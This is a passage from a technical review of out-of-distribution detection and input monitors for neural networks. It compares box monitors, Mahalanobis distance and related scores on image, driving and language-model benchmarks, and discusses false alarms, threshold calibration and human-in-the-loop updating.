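Choosing the right features in advance would require knowing which unfamiliar objects will appear. On a ViT, using the 32 components that best suited ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs considerably worse. Li and colleagues explain the difficulty with a single feature that follows a Gaussian with variance 1, centred at 0 for ID inputs and at 2 for OOD inputs. Ranking inputs by their distance from 0, the true ID mean, gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Ranking them by the value itself, with larger values counted as more unusual, gives 92.1%. If the OOD inputs were centred at −2 instead, the second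 ranking would give 7.9%.

Relative Mahalanobis and ViM are both meant to cancel irrelevant variation using ID data alone. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together, while ViM combines features with class scores. Li and colleagues found that both methods helped on the ResNets, but on the ViTs they made little difference or did worse than the plain Mahalanobis distance. The distance with selected components beat both on every network. Adding the normalised Mahalanobis and confidence scores together helped some networks on textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two OOD sets.

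A better description of the training data can make detection worse. On ResNet-50 features, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into the Euclidean distance. At each step, the Gaussians fitted the ID data less well, but AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose. One likely explanation is that the fitted covariance magnifies small deviations in directions where training features hardly vary, and many of those directions are irrelevant. This raises a doubt about GCOS, which places its artificial outliers in such directions, although the irrelevant ones may differ from task to task.

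### Consequences for boxes, Gaussians and virtual outliers

When an unknown object and a known one have the same features, a detector can't reject the first without also rejecting the second. Suppose a dog has the same feature vector as a correctly classified training cat. The network then predicts "cat" for the dog, and a box monitor on that layer always accepts it, because the boxes contain every such training vector. A distance detector accepts the dog unless the cat is among the 5% of ID inputs it rejects. Splitting boxes or removing their empty corners doesn't help, since this only excludes regions without training data.

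Virtual outliers have a related limit because they are points in an existing feature space. In the fur-and-wings network, VOS could train the output layer to reject (0.5, 0.8), but no point in that space represents a muzzle. Training also changes the earlier layers, because the outlier loss includes real objects. But those objects all belong to known classes, so the network has no examples from which to learn which details distinguish a dog.

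The earlier layers can learn new features from real outliers, because the images pass through the whole network, but those features may not suit the unknown objects it meets later. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with a third class, "other", containing cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly classified bottles and cans as "other" but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

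On CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure improved detection on most OOD sets with new classes but not on handwritten digits. The network's accuracy also fell by more than 10% on images of known classes that were blurred, noisy or from another source. Training a network to make low-confidence predictions on many unusual images can evidently make it worse at recognising unusual images of known classes.

### Blank images and stripes

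Detectors can be expected to miss some unfamiliar objects that resemble a known class. *In or Out?* (2023) reports such misses for ImageNet detectors, including fur seals, which look like the known class "sea lion", and donuts, which look like bagels. But some detectors also accept synthetic images that resemble nothing in the training data. The Mahalanobis distance, its relative version and ViM each failed on several kinds of synthetic image with at least 21 of the 26 ImageNet networks tested.

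At least some of these failures have a different cause from the dog example. Müller and Hein fixed some by dividing each feature vector by its norm, which shows that the features did contain the difference between these inputs and the training data, but the distance had hidden it. So a blank image that passes doesn't prove that the network has lost the relevant information.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* cites synthetic images as a weakness of Mahalanobis-style scores and a reason to consider other shapes. But its benchmark uses existing image collections, so it doesn't show that boxes do better on flat colours or noise.

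Detectors that rely on class scores also miss some unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues found that confidence, entropy, energy and the largest class score all performed about as badly as guessing on photographs of striped surfaces, which networks often classified with high confidence. Li and colleagues didn't test VOS, but it also uses energy to detect unfamiliar inputs. To detect striped images, VOS would have to change their scores during training without training on any.

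### Should a monitor look for unfamiliar inputs or for errors?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor should aim to stop wrong predictions rather than detect out-of-distribution inputs. They treat an input's origin only as a clue to whether the prediction is wrong. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly, and call the task of rejecting everything else "out-of-model-scope detection". Under this definition, a monitor should accept a foggy photograph that the network classifies correctly and reject a clear photograph of a familiar object that it misclassifies.

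To test how far the two goals differ, they simulated a perfect OOD detector using the true ID and OOD labels. They tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers, pairing each dataset with nine OOD sets. Three sets contained new classes, three had brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three had adversarial images. With two architectures, this gave 54 tests.

In the 18 tests with new classes, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. The rest were errors on in-distribution images, which it accepts by definition. It did worse on altered and adversarial images, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

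The exact share depends on the mix of inputs. If a fraction r of inputs shows new classes and the network errs on a fraction e of the others, a perfect OOD detector catches

r / (r + (1 − r) · e)

of all errors. With equal numbers of ID and OOD images and an error rate of 7%, this is about 93%. If one input in 1,000 is OOD and the error rate is 5%, it falls to about 2%. The objection is therefore much stronger for a system in ordinary use than the experiments suggest.

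Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, including the Mahalanobis distance, the box monitor, confidence and energy. The monitors ranked differently depending on whether the goal was to detect errors or OOD inputs. The box monitor caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out in the same way on OOD inputs. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the other monitors used thresholds chosen to give the best F1 score, while the box monitor has no threshold to adjust.

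They then built simple boxes, one per class, with and without the training images that the network misclassified. Leaving those images out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%. The share of rejections that were justified stayed at 68% after rounding, although their statistical test showed a small decline. These results support Henzinger and colleagues' choice to leave out misclassified images.

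Detecting errors on familiar inputs is a different problem from detecting unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel, for example, tested confidence on both tasks but treated them separately. A cat that the network mistakes for a truck has a correct label among the known classes, and more training on cats might fix the error, but a dog has no correct label if the network has no dog class. An ambiguous image of known objects can also lower the network's confidence, while an unknown object may not.

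A score that reacts to doubt about an image's label is a poor guide to whether the object is known. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, which makes the network uncertain even though the images are plainly in-distribution. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, confidence-type scores had an AUROC of only about 60%.

Both positions can be right, because one concerns the complete system and the other a single detector. Guérin's measure is better for a complete system, since users suffer from every wrong prediction, but that doesn't mean one detector should catch them all. The dogs count as errors under both definitions, and they are equally hard to detect under either because their features are those of cats.

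When an OOD input has a correct answer, though, the choice of goal changes what counts as a failure. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Score-based detectors did no better than chance, accepting about 95% of sentence pairs from a different dataset, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may well have judged many of those pairs correctly. Accepting them would then be a missed detection in OOD research but the right decision under Guérin and colleagues' goal.

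### Borrowing features from a larger network

If the classifier has discarded the relevant information, a monitor can take its features from another network. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) uses large networks pretrained on varied images, including CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and Grounding DINO, which finds objects described in words. These networks are trained to make many more distinctions than a classifier with a short list of traffic classes.

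Their monitor uses the pretrained network to compute one feature vector for the whole scene in each camera image. Without using class labels, it compares this vector with those of the training images from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. They tried four ways of describing the training features, including a mixture of Gaussians and a normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible transformation of the features into a standard Gaussian.

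The table gives FPR95 in percent. The first three detectors use a road-scene network trained on Cityscapes, and the last two use pretrained networks. GradNorm is a detector based on the network's gradients.

| Detector | Real obstacles | Inserted objects | Dense artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 97 | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| Nearest neighbours | 78 | 91 | 88 | 94 |
| GradNorm | 43 | 94 | 6 | 0 |
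| CLIP (ResNet-50) with Gaussian mixture | 36 | 66 | 47 | 43 |
| Grounding DINO with flow | 16 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Grounding DINO with a flow missed few inputs of any type, while GradNorm matched it only on fog and rain. The energy score performed at chance level, so it is a weak baseline. The road-scene network labels every pixel, and a small obstacle may hardly affect a score for the whole image. The comparison also leaves out the Mahalanobis distance, VOS and box monitors.

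The choice of density model can matter as much as the choice of features. On the inserted objects, Grounding DINO missed 2% with the flow, 58% with the Gaussian mixture and 83% with average similarity to the training images. But on real obstacles, the largest CLIP ResNet missed 37% with the flow and 23% with the mixture. Someone without OOD images would have trouble predicting which density model to use.

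The 2% result may also be partly due to the monitor responding to traces of editing, because an image generator painted these objects into Cityscapes photographs. Grounding DINO with the same flow missed 16% of the real obstacles.

Subtle changes are still hard to detect. In real rain, Grounding DINO with a flow missed about 35% of images, although it detected nearly all the artificial rain, which puts drops on the lens. In light artificial fog, the best combination missed 36% of images, and DINOv2 missed 83% to 92%. A pretrained network that gives similar features to clear and foggy scenes is useful for recognising objects in fog, but those features lack the information a monitor needs to detect the fog.

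Pretraining can also make a test too easy. Li and colleagues found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply for networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection, which is the source of the OOD images. Keser and colleagues chose their networks partly to avoid such overlap with the test data.

In a final experiment, Keser and colleagues used the monitor to filter Indian street scenes before a network trained on Cityscapes labelled their pixels. Keeping only the quarter of images that looked most familiar raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 43.6% to 49.4%. So the monitor identifies some inputs that lead to errors, even though it uses no information about the network it protects. But the filter discarded three quarters of the images, and running a second large network on every camera image takes a lot of computation. The monitor also describes the scene as a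 whole, so it can't identify which object is unfamiliar.

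## Valid inputs that are rejected because they are rare

Detectors can also reject valid inputs, such as a pedestrian crouching to tie a shoe, a car under fresh snow, or a medical question in unusual wording. If the training data contained few such examples, their features can fall outside the stored statistics, and the detector raises a false alarm.

Henzinger and colleagues distinguish two cases. If a valid input's feature vector lies just outside a box, the box fits the training data too closely, and enlarging it should help. If the vector lies far outside, the network has processed the input differently from every training input, which suggests that training data are missing. Enlarging the box that far would also take in a large region where nobody has seen a valid input.

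### Why tight boxes raise false alarms

As noted earlier, a new valid value falls outside the range of n recorded ones with probability 2/(n + 1), provided that it is exchangeable with them and there are no ties. Adding this up over d features gives the average number of intervals that a valid input violates:

expected violations = 2d / (n + 1)

The sum holds even if the features are correlated. A tight box rejects an input with even one violation, and for *BAM*, which has 1,024 features, the average is about 20 violations at the smallest cluster size (100 vectors) and about 7 at the largest (300 vectors).

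The false-alarm rate depends on how the features are correlated as well as on the average number of violations. If the features were independent, only about one valid input in 800 million would stay inside every interval. If all 1,024 features rose and fell together, the average would still be 20, but 2% of valid inputs would violate every interval and the rest would violate none. Real features lie between these two cases. Keeping false alarms below 5% for any correlation would require an average of at most 0.05 violations per valid input, or about 41,000 vectors per box.

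Clustering is the main reason the figure is so high. For a class with 10,000 vectors, the expected number of violations is 0.2 with a single box, but 20 for each box when the vectors are split into 100 equal clusters. An input passes if any of its class's boxes contains it, which helps a little. But k-means fits the clusters to the recorded vectors, not the new one, so the new vector isn't quite exchangeable with them and probably violates somewhat more intervals than the formula predicts. The drawback of using one large box instead is that it would typically span many of the regions in which a ReLU network behaves linearly, as *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* notes.

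Zero-valued features lower the average. BAM reads its features after a ReLU, so no value can fall below a recorded minimum of zero. If every feature was zero for at least one of the 100 vectors, a new input can violate only upper limits, and the average is at most 10. If half the features are also zero for every valid input of the class, it is at most 5. The risk is that a feature that is zero in all 100 vectors is occasionally positive for valid inputs. Its interval has no width, so any positive value violates it.

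### Moving the boundary

The simplest remedy is to widen every interval by a fixed percentage, such as the 10% that Henzinger and colleagues used for traffic signs. The right percentage depends on the features and on the number of vectors in each box. With 1,024 independent Gaussian features and 100 vectors per box, widening each interval by 10% lowers the average number of violations per valid input from 20 to about 11, so the box still rejects nearly every valid input. The intervals would have to be more than 80% wider for the box to accept 95% of valid inputs.

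Real features can need much less enlargement. On MNIST with five known digits, Henzinger and colleagues found that 9% removed all false alarms. They chose this value from the measured results, so new images could still cause false alarms. Enlarging by a percentage also doesn't widen an interval of zero width. The fixed margin δ that Cheng and colleagues describe widens such intervals, but the same margin may be large for one feature and negligible for another.

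BAM instead enlarges its boxes until they accept 95% of ID objects, so the data determine how much the boxes grow. This takes in the closest feature vectors first and leaves out the 5% farthest from any box, so false alarms fall mainly on the objects with the most unusual features.

A monitor can also keep tight boxes and tolerate some violations, as Hashemi and colleagues do with their Gaussian intervals and BBAS does with its graded score. Cheng and colleagues give the example of tolerating violations in two neurons. In the Gaussian example above, tolerating two would hardly help, and the monitor would have to tolerate about 28 to accept 95% of valid inputs. It would then also accept an unknown object with up to 28 extreme features, even though boxes are otherwise good at detecting a few extreme values.

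A distance threshold is easier to set because it is a single number. If it is set on 500 held-out ID inputs with a target of accepting 95% of valid inputs, the detector will usually accept between about 93% and 97% of them, as long as conditions stay the same.

### What accepting 95% costs

A monitor that accepts 95% of valid objects raises a false alarm on one in 20 of them. Cheng and colleagues give ten images a second as a realistic speed for a perception system in a car. With ten known objects in each image, the monitor would raise five false alarms a second on average. If the alarms were independent, about 40% of images would contain at least one. In practice, an object that looks unusual in one image tends to look unusual in the next, so the monitor may reject the same crouching pedestrian repeatedly.

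The 95% is also an average over all valid inputs, so a detector can meet it while rejecting an entire group. Suppose 2% of the calibration images show snow. A detector that rejects all of these and 3.1% of the others accepts 95% overall. If half the valid images in winter show snow, the same detector, with the same threshold, will reject about 52% of valid images.

### Thresholds that fit only their own data

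A Mahalanobis detector can raise many false alarms even when conditions haven't changed, if the same inputs determine both the Gaussian and the threshold. The covariance adapts to chance variation in those inputs, so their distances come out too small. For a single class with d Gaussian features and n vectors, the average squared distance is

- d for the vectors used to fit the Gaussian;
- d · (n + 1) / (n − d − 2) for new vectors from the same distribution.

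With 1,024 features and 2,000 fitted vectors, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 1,024 for the fitted vectors and about 2,100 for new valid ones. A threshold that accepts 95% of the fitted vectors would therefore reject practically every new valid one. Setting the threshold on separate in-distribution inputs corrects the false-alarm rate, but the covariance estimate remains poor. With 100,000 fitted vectors, the average for new valid vectors is only about 1,035.

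Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, report this kind of overfitting in a robot that reads industrial gauges. They trained two networks to predict the next video frame, one on successful inspections and one on known failures such as a partly hidden gauge. They then compared seven scores for how unusual a video looks, setting each score's threshold from 45 successful and 37 failed calibration videos. The OOD test videos showed shadows, glare or blur.

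The Mahalanobis distance detected all 53 OOD videos at every threshold. But Ho and colleagues found it prone to overfitting the calibration set and warn that it can reject successful inspections that merely look different. Inverting the covariance was unstable with so many dimensions. Regularizing it or reducing the number of dimensions made it more stable but removed much of the difference between normal and OOD videos. In videos about ten seconds long, the distance flagged OOD videos about six seconds before a human observer noticed a problem. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of such early warnings because of the overfitting.

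The published figures don't show how many false alarms the overfitting caused. For thresholds at the 90%, 95% and 100% levels of the calibration scores, the main results list exactly 90%, 95% and 100% of successes as correctly recognised. These look like the intended rates rather than measurements, because no whole number out of 45 test videos gives 90% or 95%.

Ho and colleagues preferred to score videos by the network's error in predicting its own features for the next frame. At the 90% threshold, this score correctly classified about 91% of successes, 92% of known failures and 91% of OOD videos. Raising the threshold to 95% reduced the share of OOD videos classified correctly to 77%. They don't claim a statistical guarantee for new videos, because changes in the surroundings, the operator or the hardware can make the calibration data unrepresentative. All their videos came from two sites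 within one month.

### Keeping reworded questions inside the boxes

Changing the network can also reduce false alarms by bringing different versions of the same input closer together. *LoRA-BAM* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a language model fine-tuned on medical exam questions. The monitor should accept a paraphrase of a medical question but reject questions on other subjects.

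LoRA fine-tunes a layer by keeping its original weights W fixed and training two small matrices, A and B. For an input vector v, the layer then outputs Wv + BAv. The monitor records Av, which has 32 values in this experiment. With so few features, tight boxes are less of a problem than in BAM, since a valid input is expected to fall outside a box built from 100 vectors on only about 0.6 features.

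The monitor builds one box per cluster, as BAM does, but widens each interval in proportion to the standard deviation σ of that feature within the cluster:

[l_j − Δ · σ_j, u_j + Δ · σ_j]

A feature that varies more gets a wider margin. The monitor accepts a question if any box contains its vector, and Δ is chosen so that 95% of held-out in-distribution questions pass.

Wu and colleagues also add a term to the fine-tuning loss that penalizes the distance between the feature vectors of each training question and a paraphrase of it written by another language model. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 100 questions from each of five other subjects. The table gives the percentage of questions rejected, so lower is better in the first column of results and higher is better in the others.

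| Fine-tuning and detector | Medical paraphrases | Anatomy | Biology | Nutrition | Law | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, boxes with Δ = 1 | 9 | 22 | 34 | 39 | 55 | 54 |
| Ordinary, Mahalanobis | 6 | 24 | 52 | 35 | 81 | 97 |
| With paraphrases, boxes with Δ = 1 | 40 | 90 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| With paraphrases, boxes accepting 95% | 3 | 55 | 58 | 91 | 95 | 84 |
| With paraphrases, Mahalanobis | 7 | 25 | 49 | 35 | 96 | 77 |

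After training with paraphrases, the calibrated boxes rejected fewer valid paraphrases than the Mahalanobis distance did, and they rejected more questions from four of the five other subjects. A third detector, based on the angle to the average training vector, rejected 9% of the paraphrases and did worse than the boxes on every subject except law.

The boxes alone don't explain this advantage. With ordinary fine-tuning and Δ = 1, they rejected more paraphrases than the distance did and were better only on nutrition. The new loss raised the share of rejected paraphrases at Δ = 1 from 9% to 40%, perhaps because the training questions moved closer together and the boxes shrank with them. At Δ = 0.2, the share was 77%. The loss helped by separating the subjects better, so a larger Δ could admit the paraphrases and still exclude most other questions.

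Wu and colleagues tested one small model with one fine-tuning dataset and few random seeds. Their OOD subjects include anatomy, which medical exams also cover. If the model can answer some of the anatomy questions, rejecting those is a false alarm, but Wu and colleagues count it as a success in their table.

### Updating the statistics after deployment

Some rare inputs don't appear until a system is in use. If a person confirms that a rejected input was valid, the box monitor can widen the nearest box of the input's class to include it, as it would for a new training input.

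One can also update a Gaussian one vector at a time. If class c has N_c vectors, there are N vectors in total and a new vector z joins class c, the updated mean and shared covariance are

μ_c′ = μ_c + (z − μ_c) / (N_c + 1)

S′ = [ N · S + (N_c / (N_c + 1)) · (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ ] / (N + 1)

If an input is approved by mistake, adding its feature vector to a class with 1,000 earlier vectors moves the Gaussian's mean by only about a thousandth of the distance from the mean to the new vector. But a box limit moves all the way to the new value, and later inputs never move it back.

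For example, suppose someone wrongly approves the vector (0.20, 0.24) for class A in the nine-vector example. A's box grows from 0.30–0.52 and 0.45–0.51 to 0.20–0.52 and 0.24–0.51, about 6.5 times its former area. It now accepts (0.30, 0.30), which is far from A's training vectors and has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 30 from A's original mean. With 1,024 features, one mistaken approval can move hundreds of limits. An engineer can't tell from the limits alone which input moved them, so undoing the mistake requires rebuilding the box from a stored copy of the approved vectors. Requiring several similar approvals before widening a box would reduce the risk but prolong the false alarms.

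### Asking a person about rejected inputs

Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Into the unknown*, developed a monitor that learns from such corrections while the network is running. They call this active monitoring. For each input the monitor rejects, it asks a person for the correct label. It clusters each class as before, usually after converting the features to principal components, but replaces the yes-or-no box check with a distance:

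distance(z) = largest value of |z_j − c_j| / r_j over all features j

Here c is the centre of a cluster and r_j is the radius of its box in feature j. The monitor takes the smallest distance over the clusters of the predicted class. If this distance is 1.3, the cluster's box would have to be 30% larger to contain the vector. The monitor rejects an input if the distance exceeds the class's threshold, which is initially 1.

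What happens next depends on the person's answer. If the network was right, the warning was a false alarm. The monitor doesn't respond to each one, but adapts when the share of justified warnings drops below a chosen level, normally 90%. It then moves the cluster centres and raises the class's threshold t:

t′ = t + (distance − t) · s* / s

In this formula, s is the number of samples collected for the class, and s* is normally 5% of the average number of training samples per class. With s* = 300 and s = 6,000, a valid input at a distance of 1.5 raises the threshold from 1 to only 1.025. One mistaken approval therefore has much less effect than it would on an ordinary box. But each increase applies to every feature and every cluster of the class, and this rule never lowers the threshold.

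If the person names a class the network doesn't know, the system stores the example. Once it has enough examples, it trains a copy of the network to recognise the new class and extends the monitor. The copy supports the monitoring and isn't meant to replace the original network.

Kueffner and colleagues tested the system on five image datasets, starting with about half the classes. On most datasets, the monitor could query at most 5% of the images. The table gives the percentage of warnings that were justified, either because the image's class was unknown or because the network had misclassified an image from a known class. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

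| Dataset | Adaptive distance | Ordinary boxes | Confidence below 0.9 | Random warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 81 | 60 | 71 | 48 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 74 | 54 | 70 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 61 | 53 | 41 |
| Traffic signs | 67 | 70 | 75 | 29 |
| EMNIST | 81 | 71 | 69 | 39 |

The adaptive monitor gave the most reliable warnings on every dataset except the traffic signs, and it made fewer queries over time, but between 19% and 33% of its warnings were false alarms. About half the images initially belonged to unknown classes, which lowered these rates and is also why random warnings were right so often. In a system that rarely encounters unknown objects, a much larger share of the warnings would be false.

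With fewer questions, a monitor may also learn fewer classes. On EMNIST, the adaptive monitor learned 42 of the 47 classes, while the other three methods learned all of them. The updated networks were sometimes much less accurate than networks trained on all classes from the start (54% compared with 79% on CIFAR-10).

Kueffner and colleagues also retrained networks to bring training inputs closer to their cluster centres, which is similar to the aim of the paraphrase loss in LoRA-BAM. On the three datasets they tested, retraining raised the share of justified warnings by at most one percentage point, but it increased the number of traffic-sign classes learned from 37 to 42. In separate tests without updating, the monitors for the retrained networks generally detected more unknown inputs, but raised more false alarms on some datasets.

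The approach depends on a person who can supply correct labels. Kueffner and colleagues acknowledge that such a person may not exist in some fields, such as medical imaging, and their experiments assume that the person answers immediately. A car can't wait for an answer, so it needs a safe response to a rejected object before the answer arrives. The answer can only prevent later false alarms.
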